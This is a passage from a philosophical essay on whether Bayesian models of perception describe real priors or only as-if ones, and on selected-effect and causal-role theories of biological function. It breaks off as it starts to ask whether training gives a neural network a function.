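People perceive vertical lines more precisely than diagonal ones. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones, and a person expects all angles equally often and minimizes squared error (*p* = 2). A researcher who assumes *p* = 4 will conclude that the person expects vertical lines twice as often as diagonal ones, and one who assumes *p* = 8 will conclude eight times as often. Both models will fit as well as the true one.

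Changing the amount of noise usually resolves this ambiguity, because models that make the same predictions at one noise level predict different changes in error at another. The earlier example of speed estimation shows why, although its asymmetric loss lies outside the family that Hahn and colleagues studied. One observer has a prior with mean 0 and a loss function that weights underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates. The other has a prior with mean 1.91 and minimizes squared error. Both priors have variance 4.

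| Noise variance | Asymmetric loss, prior mean 0 | Squared error, prior mean 1.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 12 | 2.67 | 2.93 |

The entries are the best reports for a measurement of 6. At a noise variance of 4, the observers' reports match for every measurement. In fog they differ, because the two biases grow at different rates. The asymmetric loss shifts the report in proportion to the standard deviation of the posterior, which rises from 1.41 to 1.73, while the prior shifts it in proportion to the weight on the prior, which rises from one half to three quarters.

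Hahn and colleagues prove that, for nearly all models in their family, two small but different noise levels are enough to identify the encoding, the prior and the loss. The researcher doesn't need to know the size of either noise level. In simulations, even 40,000 trials at a single noise level were sometimes too few to identify the loss, and using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials.

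They also reanalyzed an experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials from a single duration, the best and worst loss functions usually differed by less than 5 in log likelihood. The same number of trials from two very different durations could raise the difference above 20. All the data together favored a loss function with a high power, such as *p* = 8, over the squared error that researchers often assume. They also favored a nearly uniform prior, which matched the angles in the experiment.

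The "nearly all" excludes many models of time and other magnitudes, in which noise grows in proportion to the magnitude (Weber's law) and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With these models, researchers cannot separate the prior from the loss, however many noise levels they test. Such models are vanishingly rare among all possible models, but not among the ones that researchers use. Hahn and colleagues suggest first getting people used to a different range of stimuli, which should change their prior. So far they have shown only in simulations that this would work.

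### Which claims can be refuted

Identifying the parts of a model doesn't test the model. Exactly one straight line passes through any two points, so two points identify the line but can't refute the claim that the relationship is straight. Hahn and colleagues' theorems likewise assume that the person is Bayesian. To test that assumption, Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating answers from the fitted model and checking whether these reproduce people's errors and variability.

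A claim can be refutable even when its parts aren't identifiable. Choices can't distinguish an observer with a prior of 0.8 for A from one who has even priors but considers missing A four times as bad as missing B. But if someone says B when the evidence is a third as probable under A as under B, and says A when it is only a fifth as probable, neither description fits.

| Claim | What would refute it |
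|---|---|
| The system maximizes some utility function, which can depend on its actions in any way | Nothing |
| The system maximizes some reward attached to states, which can be constant | Nothing |
| The person pursues a given goal, with some unknown set of biases | Nothing |
| The person's rule is optimal for some prior, given the likelihood and the losses | A rule that another rule beats in every state |
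| The shopper maximizes some utility function of goods, and more is better | Two purchases like those on Monday and Tuesday |
| The person minimizes expected loss for a stated prior, likelihood and loss | Any reliable difference from the best response |

The claim that goalkeepers act optimally because they dislike looking idle belongs in the first row if researchers can set the strength of that dislike to whatever value fits the behaviour, and in the last row if they measure it beforehand.

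## Whether priors and likelihoods are real or as-if

Even when researchers can work out which prior and loss function fit a person's answers, the person may have neither. For example, a device that halves every speed it measures gives the same estimates as an ideal observer whose prior variance equals its noise variance, yet the device contains no probabilities.

On the as-if reading, also called instrumentalism, a Bayesian model predicts behavior, but its priors, likelihoods and updates need not correspond to anything in the mind. On the realist reading, they correspond to mental states and processes. Theoretical Bayesians are realists, while methodological Bayesians make no claim either way.

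Whether priors and likelihoods are real or as-if is a separate question from whether a model is descriptive or normative, because a model can describe behavior correctly even if its parts correspond to nothing in the head. Four claims are possible about a person who reports a speed of 3 after measuring 6.

| | As-if | Realist |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The person answers like someone with a prior variance of 4 | The person has a prior with variance 4 and uses it, whether or not it matches the world |
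| Normative | 3 is the ideal answer, and the person arrives at it somehow | 3 is the ideal answer, and the person reaches it by combining an accurate prior with the measurement |

### Touch, sight and look-up tables

*Bayes in the Brain* (Colombo and Seriès, 2012) argues that researchers should, for now, give Bayesian models of perception an as-if reading. Its main example is a 2002 experiment by Ernst and Banks, in which people used touch, sight or both to judge which of two ridges was taller.

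If the errors of the two senses are independent and normally distributed, and all heights are equally probable beforehand, the best estimate weights each sense by the reciprocal of its variance. The variance of the combined estimate is

touch variance × sight variance / (touch variance + sight variance).

If the variance is 4 for touch and 1 for sight, touch gets 20% of the weight and sight 80%. If touch indicates a height of 50 millimeters and sight 55, the best estimate is 54, with a variance of 0.8. Ernst and Banks measured the variance for each sense alone, at four levels of visual noise, and used these measurements to predict the variance for both senses together. The variance of people's judgments came very close to the prediction.

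Colombo and Seriès accept the result but not the inference that the brain performs this calculation. The experiment compared people's performance with a benchmark and did not examine the process behind it. In 2009 Maloney and Mamassian showed that an observer with a look-up table could do equally well. Such an observer stores a response for each combination of sensory readings and adjusts it after rewards, without representing any probabilities.

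Colombo and Seriès also point out that modelers usually choose priors and loss functions for mathematical convenience. Ernst and Banks assumed that all heights were equally probable and that people minimize squared error, but gave no evidence that people penalize errors this way. Choosing assumptions for convenience shows that the modelers weren't trying to describe a mechanism, though a convenient assumption can still be true. A bigger problem for realists is that a flat prior has no effect on the estimate. Knill and Pouget called experiments of this kind perhaps the most persuasive evidence that the brain computes with probability distributions, but Ernst and Banks's experiment can't show that people combine a prior with sensory evidence.

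Maloney and Mamassian proposed a better test, the transfer criterion. People learn two tasks with different priors and loss functions, then face a new combination of those priors and loss functions. In the speed example, suppose the noise variance and prior variance are both 4 and the measurement is 6. If the first task has a prior mean of 0 and squared error, the best report is 3. If the second has a prior mean of 4 and penalizes underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates, the best report is 5.95. The new task combines the first task's prior with the second task's loss function, so the best report is 3.95. Someone who has learned the priors and losses separately can give that answer almost at once, while someone who has learned only which answers score well has to practice again.

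Colombo and Seriès name a 2004 study by Adams, Graf and Ernst as a rare experiment of roughly this kind. People normally assume that light comes from above, which lets them tell bumps from dents by their shading. After experience with objects that seemed to be lit from another direction, people judged shapes differently, and the change carried over to a different task, judging how light or dark a surface was. One revised assumption about lighting explains both changes, whereas if each task had its own look-up table, both tables would have had to change together.

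Colombo and Seriès warn that people's priors and loss functions may be specific to a task, in which case a failure to transfer to a new task would not show that a person had no prior. But this defense makes realism harder to support, because if a prior affects only the task in which someone learned it, its effects are hard to distinguish from those of a lookup table for that task.

### Pea plants and changing priors

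In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla defends the realist reading. He argues that when a Bayesian model explains behavior well, we have good reason to believe it at least approximately describes actual mental states and processes. Physicists believe in subatomic particles for the same kind of reason. Someone who doubts all unobservable entities can doubt priors too, but Rescorla sees no good argument for doubting only priors.

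The philosopher Ned Block replies that evolution favors behavior that fits Bayesian norms, no matter how an organism produces it. His example is an experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each pea plant's roots between two pots. Both pots supplied the same amount of nutrients on average, but the supply was constant in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and in the variable pot when they were scarce.

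Expected utility theory can recommend this. A plant that needs 3 units to survive should prefer a steady 4 units to an even chance of 2 or 6, but an even chance of 0 or 4 to a steady 2. Pea plants have no nervous system, so Block thinks we can be fairly sure that they don't represent these probabilities. He argues that the same may be true of human perception.

Rescorla agrees about the plants but not about perception. Pea plants' roots respond to real frequencies in the soil, which a system can do without having degrees of belief. Nobody has specified a prior or likelihood for a pea plant, or used one to make precise predictions about several different phenomena. By contrast, a 2018 model of how people track their position as they move explains both why they overshoot more when visual motion is degraded and why they undershoot distant targets. Rescorla says no rival without Bayesian inference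 explains as much.

His other main example, the model of speed perception by Weiss and colleagues, is weaker. The argument for realism works only if the model's success would be hard to explain unless the prior exists. But modelers can reshape this prior to accommodate results that don't fit, so the model's success isn't hard to explain without it.

Rescorla's better argument is that realism can explain how behavior changes. In a 2011 experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, people reproduced distances in virtual reality, and their answers shifted toward the average of the distances in that session. A realist can say that people learned a new prior from the distances they experienced. Trial and error can't easily explain the shift, because people received no feedback once a few practice trials were over. Block answers that a system that behaves as if it had a prior might also behave as if that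 prior had changed. Rescorla replies that this only suggests another explanation is possible, and that critics need to provide one.

A simple candidate is to report the midpoint between the current measurement and the average of recent ones. This requires neither feedback nor probabilities, and it produces the same kind of shift. But it always gives the measurement half the weight. If the noise variance is 4, a Bayesian should raise that weight from one half to three quarters when the variance of the distances rises from 4 to 12. An experimenter could distinguish the two strategies by changing the spread of the distances while keeping their average fixed.

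If people passed, a defender of the rule could add a running estimate of the spread and use it to set the weight. The rule would then store an average and a variance, update both from experience and weight them against the noise. Such a system seems to lack nothing that a person with a normally distributed prior has. The dispute is therefore partly about how much structure a state needs before it counts as a prior.

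### Other ways to represent uncertainty

Some philosophers make a much broader claim than Rescorla's. Jakob Hohwy, for example, has written that the brain is "literally Bayesian". In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (2018), Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann reply that the evidence doesn't justify realism, and they recommend remaining agnostic.

They object to the common argument that minds must be Bayesian because they have to cope with uncertainty. Probability theory is only one way to represent uncertainty. Another, the imprecise probability framework, uses a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It can explain a well-known pattern in how people bet on two urns. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Within either urn, people don't care which color they bet on, but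 most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one.

No single set of probabilities fits these choices if people care only about their chance of winning. Someone who is indifferent between the colors in the unknown urn must give each a probability of one half, the same as in the known urn. But if they think the probability of red in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and judge bets by the worst case, a $1 bet on red is worth 40 cents in the unknown urn and 50 cents in the known one.

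Colombo and colleagues add that precise probabilities are a special case of imprecise ones, so any evidence for the Bayesian framework also supports the more general framework. This is true only in a weak sense, because a theory that allows ranges of probabilities rules out fewer results and so gains less support when people behave as if they had precise probabilities.

Colombo and colleagues also list perceptual results that seem to contradict Bayesian models. For example, when two objects have the same weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Some researchers call this illusion "anti-Bayesian" because people expect smaller objects to be lighter, and combining that expectation with the evidence should make the smaller object feel lighter. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that modelers might accommodate such results with other priors, likelihoods or loss functions.

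They then use Bayes' rule to show how rivals weaken the case for realism. Let *h* be the prior probability of a theory that entails some evidence, and let α be the probability of that evidence if the theory is false. After the evidence comes in, the theory's probability is

*h* / (*h* + α(1 − *h*)).

If *h* is 0.5 and α is 0.9, meaning that rival theories would probably produce the same evidence, the probability rises only to 0.53. If α is 0.1, it rises to 0.91. Many independent successes can make up for a high α. Ten of them, each with α at 0.9, raise the probability to 0.74. But if one rival, such as a general ability to learn which responses are rewarded, would account for all ten together, they raise the probability little more than a single result would. Realists therefore need experiments in which the rival theories predict a different result from theirs.

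### What a model of inputs and outputs can be used for

In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel think this debate pays too little attention to how Bayesian modelers use their models. Modelers often start with an ideal observer, adjust it until it fits people's behavior, and then use it to develop hypotheses about algorithms and the brain.

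In their example, people see a bar and assign it to category A or B. The categories are equally common, and lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 10 centimeters in A and 12 in B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The log odds that a bar of length *x* belongs to B are 2(*x* − 11), so an ideal observer minimizing errors answers A for bars shorter than 11 centimeters and B for longer ones. Real people shift gradually from A to B as length increases, and might call an 11.5-centimeter bar B only 73% of the time.

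At least two mechanisms could explain this departure. People might draw one sample from their posterior, which gives B a probability of 0.73 at that length. Or they might apply the ideal cutoff but misperceive the bar's length. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 centimeters would also produce 73% B answers. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could double the standard deviation of both categories, which would lower the posterior for B at 11.5 centimeters to 0.56. If people were sampling, the proportion of B answers would also fall to 56%. If they were misperceiving the length, it would stay at 73%, because the best cutoff would still be 11 centimeters.

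An ideal observer can thus lead researchers to a mechanism even if it doesn't describe one. Colombo and Seriès agree that a model's success is a reason to investigate why it succeeds. Zednik and Jäkel say the strategy isn't foolproof and expect different researchers to reach conflicting explanations. Their account is a good answer to the complaint that Bayesians ignore mechanisms, but it doesn't establish realism about the ideal observer.

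Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that a model can deserve a realist reading even if it covers only inputs and outputs. Philosophers tend to treat such "black-box" models as instrumentalist and models of mechanisms as realist, but Williams and Drayson separate the question of whether a model describes mechanisms from the question of whether to read it realistically. A model can leave out a mechanism without implying that there is none, so Marr's computational level is not inherently instrumentalist. Conversely, someone can use a detailed model of neural processing while treating its talk of inference as a useful fiction.

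They rely on a broad test of what is real, on which a scientific theory commits us to treating as real whatever its explanations require. For example, some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years, which biologists explain by the fact that prime-numbered cycles minimize overlap with the cycles of other species. This explanation is about something real, even though it doesn't describe the insects' physiology.

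This is a fair point about realism in general, but it supports a weaker claim than Rescorla's, because realism about an explanation doesn't establish realism about each term in its equation. The cicada explanation doesn't require cicadas to represent prime numbers. Similarly, a black-box model might correctly explain why a response to speed is useful, even if nobody who responds that way has a prior.

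### Changing the prior and the cost together

Some experiments can distinguish people who have learned a prior from people who have learned only what to do. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, relied on the fact that different combinations of prior and loss function can require the same behavior. They called such combinations metamers, a term from color science for physically different lights that look the same. They switched people from one combination to another and looked for changes in behavior.

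The two observers who reported a speed of 3.95 in clear air show why behavior might change even when the best response does not. Suppose someone moves from the first observer's situation (a prior mean of 0, with underestimates penalized three times as heavily as overestimates) to the second's (a prior mean of 1.91, with squared error). The best report is still 3.95, so a person who learns purely by trial and error has no reason to change. But a person with a separate prior and loss function has to update both and may update them at different speeds, so their report could change.

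| What the person has learned | Report for a measurement of 6 |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 3.95 |
| The new prior only | 4.91 |
| The new loss function only | 3.00 |
| Both changes | 3.95 |

A temporary departure from the best response is therefore evidence for Bayesian learning, whereas researchers usually count closeness to the optimum as support for a Bayesian model.

Sohn and Jazayeri used two tasks that researchers had explained in Bayesian terms. In interval timing, people reproduce a length of time. In visuomotor rotation, they compensate for a cursor that moves at an angle to the hand controlling it. The results supported Bayesian learning in interval timing but not in visuomotor rotation.

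The positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one. Learning by trial and error alone gives no reason for behavior to change when the best response stays the same. But a person who updated the prior and the loss function together might show little change, and a person who had a prior but was slow to revise it might show none during the experiment. The rotation result removes a reason to believe that people use priors in that task, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

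### Looking for the prior in the brain

If priors are real, something in the brain must represent them. Rescorla describes two main proposals. In one, a neuron's fluctuating activity provides samples from a probability distribution. In the other, the activity of a group of neurons encodes the distribution's parameters. Each neuron responds most to a preferred value. The mean is the average of these values, weighted by each neuron's spike count, and the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes.

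With this code, the brain could combine touch and sight by adding spikes, without any neuron having to multiply probabilities. Suppose neurons for touch produce 20 spikes centered on 50 millimeters, and neurons for sight produce 80 centered on 55. Together they produce 100 spikes centered on 54, the same estimate that the Bayesian formula gave for variances of 4 and 1. The total also gives the right variance, because 100 spikes correspond to a variance of 0.8 if 20 correspond to 4 and 80 correspond to 1.

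Rescorla accepts that researchers have yet to confirm any single theory of this kind. He also notes that the search for neural priors presupposes realism. That explains why realists find the research worthwhile, but even a careful search doesn't show that neural priors exist.

Some of the most relevant evidence again comes from interval timing. *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics* (Sohn, Narain and colleagues, 2019) studied monkeys that reproduced time intervals, and found that prior expectations warp the representation of time in the frontal cortex. This warping can have the same effect as a prior. If equal steps in time produce smaller steps in neural activity near the ends of the expected range, a system that reads out this activity will shift its estimates of extreme intervals toward the middle. Artificial neural networks that performed the task supported this explanation.

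Realists can cite the finding as evidence of an internal state that depends on past intervals and affects new estimates as a prior should. But the prior appears to be built into the response to each interval, so the brain need not keep a separate prior and multiply it by a likelihood. Whether this counts as Bayesian inference depends on how literally one takes Bayes' rule.

### Testing for Bayes' rule itself

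Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), accept that the claim "cognition is Bayesian" is hard to refute at the computational level. They suggest also testing a narrower hypothesis, that the mind's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule. An algorithm can have an inaccurate prior and assume the wrong rewards, as long as it uses the rule. Some models based on sampling would not meet this definition, even though their designers intended them as Bayesian.

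Researchers can test whether priors and likelihoods are real in a particular task by comparing models of that task. If the best-fitting model applies Bayes' rule, that supports the claim that they are real, and if another kind of model fits best, that counts against it. When both kinds predict the same answers, researchers need more data.

In the bar task, for example, when the categories are equally common, a person who applies Bayes' rule and a person who compares each bar with a cutoff of 11 centimeters give identical answers. If B becomes four times as common as A, the Bayesian should lower the cutoff to about 10.3 centimeters, while the other person might keep the old one. But if a modeler allows the non-Bayesian model a new cutoff for every condition, it can match the Bayesian model again.

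Xue and Rahnev therefore recommend simple tasks with many conditions. They suggest having people judge the tilt of striped patches in 64 conditions, which combine four priors, four reward structures and four levels of contrast. A Bayesian model has to account for all 64 with the same rule, so an experimenter can check whether people combine priors, rewards and sensory evidence as the rule requires. This design extends the idea behind the transfer criterion, although Xue and Rahnev don't require people to succeed on new combinations without practice.

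They consider confidence an especially good test because experimenters often ask people how likely they are to be right, which is what Bayes' rule calculates. The main alternative is that people base their confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence. In the bar task, a 12.5-centimeter bar has a 95% chance of belonging to B when both categories have a standard deviation of 1, but only 68% when the standard deviation is 2. A Bayesian should therefore be less confident in the second case, while someone who judges only by the bar's distance from the 11-centimeter cutoff would be equally confident in both.

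Xue and Rahnev, who propose the test, cite three studies in which models without Bayes' rule explained confidence better, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. Two of the studies are their own work with Medha Shekhar, from 2024 and 2025, and the third is by Locke, Landy and Mamassian, from 2022. The title of a conference abstract from the University of Texas at Austin, *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, suggests the same conclusion. If B is four times as common as A, a Bayesian who sees an 11-centimeter bar should be 80% confident in B, while someone whose confidence ignored the prior would be 50% confident.

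Failure on this test would not refute every form of realism. A person who draws samples from a learned distribution may never explicitly apply Bayes' rule, yet the distribution could still be a real mental state. Xue and Rahnev also say that computational-level models would remain viable after repeated failures, but as normative or abstract accounts of cognition rather than descriptions of its algorithms.

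### Single tasks and whole minds

So far, the results support realism about priors and likelihoods more strongly in some tasks than in others. In interval timing, the support comes from both behavior and the brain. The study of lighting suggests that people can use one assumption in more than one kind of judgment. In visuomotor rotation, trial and error explains the evidence that once seemed to favor a prior equally well. In judgments of confidence, the leading alternative to Bayes' rule currently fits the data better.

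This is a poor basis for calling the whole brain Bayesian. A claim about every mental process needs support from more than a few well-chosen tasks, and one clear exception refutes it. But the exceptions don't refute realist claims about individual tasks. The same person could store a prior for time intervals and rely on practiced responses when steering a rotated cursor, just as someone might work out an unfamiliar sum but know 7 × 8 by heart.

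Whether priors are real or as-if matters most when only part of a task changes. If people really have separate priors and loss functions for timing, an experimenter who changes only the penalties can reuse the fitted prior to predict the new answers. In visuomotor rotation, a prior fitted to people's movements may summarize them accurately but be useless for predicting movements under new penalties.

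## Functions fixed by a history of selection

A prior that predicts someone's answers doesn't show which of those answers are mistakes. If two observers both measure a speed of 6, and one reports 3 while the other reports 5, describing their reports shows only that they differ. If a cash register skips every tenth item, we can call that a fault because its makers built it to add. Nobody built the visual system, so the normative reading needs some other reason to call one of its outputs an error rather than just different.

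Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that what a system is supposed to do depends on its history. What such systems usually do can't be the standard, because most mating displays of some species may fail to attract a mate, yet attracting one is still their function. Resemblance to things that work isn't enough either, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not a defective oar.

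### The heart's pumping and its noise

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes much of the later literature as a refinement of this idea, though some contributors deny it, including Millikan, who published a historical definition in 1984. Wright did not take "because" to refer to what earlier Xs had done, and Millikan objects that this leaves it unclear how a fact about the present could have put X there.

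Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, tied the "because" to natural selection. On Neander's definition, the function of a part of an organism is to do whatever earlier parts of the same type did that

1. contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives), and
2. caused natural selection to favor the genotype that produces the part.

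A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and ancestral hearts did both. But only the pumping kept the ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's selected-effect function and the noise is a by-product.

It can be hard to tell which of a trait's effects is its function. In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller (1998) gives the example of polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. Since the same bears have warm coats and heavy ones, counting their offspring can't show whether the coat's function is warmth or weight. Answering that requires finding out how the coat helps a bear survive.

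The first condition matters too. Some fruit flies carry a gene that disables sperm containing the rival version, so 95–99% of a male's working sperm carry the gene. This effect explains why the gene persists. But biologists don't call disabling sperm the gene's function, because it doesn't help the fly, and males with two copies of the gene are sterile or die before they mature.

A selected-effect function sets a standard for a trait without implying that anyone ought to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that defenders of such functions regard their norms as descriptive. A heart that doesn't pump fails to do what hearts were selected for, but the conclusion that anyone should repair it requires a further premise.

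### Causal roles and intentions

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines functions without reference to history. We explain how an assembly line makes a car by listing the simpler tasks that workers and machines perform and the order of those tasks. A worker's function is the task that the explanation assigns to that worker. More generally, a part has the causal-role function of doing F, relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do, if the part can do F and the explanation is a good one that relies on this ability.

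The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body, and as a noise-maker relative to an explanation of the body's characteristic noises. Cummins replies that the second explanation is hardly worth giving, because it accounts for a noise by citing smaller noises. Functional explanations are most useful when simple parts, properly organized, produce something much more sophisticated. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, so his account gives a reason not to call noise-making a function but doesn't rule it out.

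Cummins also denies that a natural part's function can explain why the part is there. Many protozoans have a contractile vacuole, an organ that expels excess water. He argues that whether a protozoan has one depends on the genes it inherits, which arose by mutation regardless of their use. Selection can eliminate a genetic plan but cannot rewrite it. This is a fair point about a single protozoan, but the elimination of rival plans can explain why nearly every member of a population has the organ, which is all a selected-effect theorist needs to explain.

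For artifacts, Cummins accepts that a function can explain a part's presence. Someone put the upright piece on a sundial because they believed that its shadow would tell the time. That belief explains why the piece is there, so the piece has its function even if the belief is false and the sundial doesn't work. A user's intention can also give an object a function. If a stone fell onto an old mosaic by accident and villagers have told the time by it for centuries, the stone may now have the function of a sundial, though that function doesn't explain why it is there.

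A designer's intentions explain the function of a cash register well, but hearts and eyes have no designer. Intentions also cannot be the basic source of norms for minds, because an intention is itself a mental state that can succeed or fail. A theory that relied on intentions would assume what it was meant to explain.

### Breakdowns and changes of use

A heart too diseased to pump still has the selected-effect function of pumping, because that function depends on what ancestral hearts did. On Cummins's account, it does not have the function of pumping, because it cannot pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), many philosophers expect a theory of function to allow for malfunction, but Cummins explicitly rejects this requirement.

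Others try to account for dysfunction without appealing to history. Some treat abnormal functioning as statistically unusual, which conflicts with Millikan's example of displays that usually fail. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that the standard reason for excluding dysfunction from accounts like Cummins's is deeply flawed, and that such accounts can give dysfunction an explanatory role. One could, for instance, compare a diseased heart with the role hearts play in healthy circulation, but this comparison already treats healthy circulation as the standard. One analysis of the faulty cash register explains how registers add, and another explains how this one adds while skipping every tenth item. The second fits the machine better, so something other than fit has to make the first the standard.

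A device that has never worked can still malfunction if its designer intended it to do something. Millikan mentions Christopher Robin, who says of a train brake he has made, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." The brake has no ancestors that stopped trains, so Millikan gives it a derived function. The ability to form intentions has a history of selection, an intention to stop a train has the function of getting the train stopped, and the brake takes its function from that intention.

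Changes of use are harder for a historical account to explain. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that were selected for flight, but flying is not their function now. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. This proposal has difficulty with traits that have stopped varying, since selection requires variation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its function while it isn't varying as long as it remains useful.

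Cummins needs no cutoff date, because causal-role functions depend on what a part can do now. Suppose pigeons had plenty of food and no predators, so that flying only wasted energy. Cummins would still say their wings have the function of enabling flight, because the wings still explain how pigeons fly. On the recent-selection account, the wings would eventually lose this function even if every pigeon continued to fly.

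### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would. Swampman's heart has the causal-role function of pumping, but it has no selected-effect function, and no designer gave it a function either.

Millikan, who had described a similar case in 1984, accepts that such a duplicate "falls under no norms", so none of its parts could be defective. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this problem was the main reason the author's colleagues rejected theories that explain the content of thoughts by selected functions.

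Millikan replies that the definition identifies what functions really are, as chemistry identifies what gold is, so it doesn't have to match what people would say about imaginary cases. Swampman's heart resembles a thing with a function in the way that fool's gold resembles gold. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has come about without a history of selection, so complexity is a reliable sign of function even though it isn't what makes something have a function.

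*What really lives in the swamp?* accepts that Swampman is not a counterexample to such a definition, but uses him to test explanations. A researcher can imagine removing the history and ask whether an explanation would work just as well. If the explanation of how Davidson recognizes a face also works for Swampman, it doesn't depend on Davidson's ancestry.

The same test applies to the three claims someone might make about a system and a function *f*. If Davidson's visual system halves the speeds it measures, so does Swampman's. If halving is ideal for Davidson, it is ideal for Swampman in the same surroundings with the same loss function. But only Davidson's visual system could halve speeds *because* halving is ideal, since chance produced Swampman's. Swampman's estimates can therefore be optimal even if his visual system has no function.

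### Flies, food or dark specks

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but a BB gun pellet can also trigger the response. Bergman describes a puzzle about whether the state inside the frog that links seeing to snapping signals a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. The answer determines which cases count as errors.

| What the frog snaps at | If the function is to detect flies | If it is to detect food | If it is to detect dark specks |
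|---|---|---|---|
| A nourishing fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fly with no nourishment | Correct | Error | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Error | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet | Error | Error | Correct |

Philosophers who want to derive what a mental state is about from its function need to choose between these answers. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Jerry Fodor in 1990 and says it has done much to convince people that the whole project might fail.

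The polar bear's coat example helps with one of the three. If equally nourishing beetles had replaced the flies, snapping would have helped the frog's ancestors just as much. So it seems to have mattered that the prey were flies only because flies are food, just as the coat's weight mattered only because it came with warmth.

Food and dark specks are harder to separate because ancestral frogs got food by responding to specks. This response would not have spread if the specks hadn't been food or if the food hadn't looked like specks. One solution is to assign the functions to different parts, so that the eye's function is to signal specks and the function of the eye and tongue together is to catch food. On this view, the eye of a frog that snaps at a pellet is working properly, even though the frog fails to catch food.

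That may satisfy a biologist, but a Bayesian modeler still has to choose a loss function. Suppose 90 of every 100 moving specks are edible and the frog snaps at all of them. If its task is to detect specks, it makes no errors, but if its task is to detect food, it makes ten errors in every 100 snaps. The history of selection is the same in both cases, so it does not determine which loss function to use.

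### Selection without reproduction

Natural selection usually works through reproduction, but some things persist while others are eliminated, without any of them leaving copies. A developing brain, for example, forms many connections between neurons and keeps only some of them. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, counts this as selection. He defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearers either to reproduce more or to last longer than others in the same population. If a connection outlasts others because it carries a useful signal, carrying that signal is its function.

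New functions can thus arise within one lifetime. Other philosophers had already allowed for functions that come from learning, but Garson's version does not require copying, which makes it a natural candidate for explaining functions in systems shaped by repeated adjustment, such as neural networks in training.

The obvious objection is that this account counts too much as selection. Hard stones on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but nobody thinks that resisting waves is their function. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. By this definition, connections that compete for the same neuron form a population, but scattered stones don't.

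Garson acknowledges that several critics have attacked this appeal to populations, and it doesn't fully solve the problem. Stones in a heap grind against one another, so a hard stone may last longer partly by wearing down its neighbors. The heap would then seem to count as a population, and grinding as a function. Garson could exclude the heap by requiring the activity to benefit some larger organized system, as with the fruit-fly gene, but he would need to say what counts as such a system. The boundary also matters in ecology, where Dussault and Bouchard (2025) find in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* that Garson's account escapes some of the objections to the older theory.

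### Beating the available alternatives

To be selected, an effect only has to be better than the alternatives that arose. Suppose an animal's visual system, like the devices in the speed example, multiplies each measurement by *k*, and its ancestors had only three variants, with *k* at 1, 0.9 and 0.7. In clear air, their average squared errors are 4, 3.28 and 2.32. If more accurate animals had more offspring, the third variant would spread, and its function would be to reduce error by shrinking the measurements. The error would be lowest, at 2, with *k* = 0.5, but no mutation produced that variant.

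A history of selection can therefore set a standard, such as keeping errors small, without specifying the ideal solution that the normative reading requires.

A variant can become common without being better than its rivals. Buller points out that selection is between variants in a shared environment. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, the difference doesn't show who is stronger. Suppose animals with *k* = 0.7 live in clear air and animals with *k* = 0.5 live in fog, where the noise variance is 12. Their errors are 2.32 and 4, so the first group may leave more descendants. It would spread because of where it lived, since 0.5 is the better setting in both places. In fog, 0.7 would have an error of 6.24.

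Buller prefers a weaker theory of function, on which a trait has a function if it is hereditary and helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, even if no alternative ever arose. On that theory, the fact that a trait has a function is even weaker evidence that it is optimal, because the trait need not have been better than any alternative.

Behavior can also be optimal while often failing at its function. Suppose a frog uses 1 unit of energy per snap, gets 10 from a meal, and can't tell edible specks from inedible ones. If 30% of specks are edible, snapping at every one gains an average of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 units per speck. This is the best policy, even though 70% of snaps catch no food.

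## Whether training fixes what a neural network is for

A neural network also has a history, and engineers can record every step of it. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. If selection gave the frog's eye a function, training might give a network one in a similar way:

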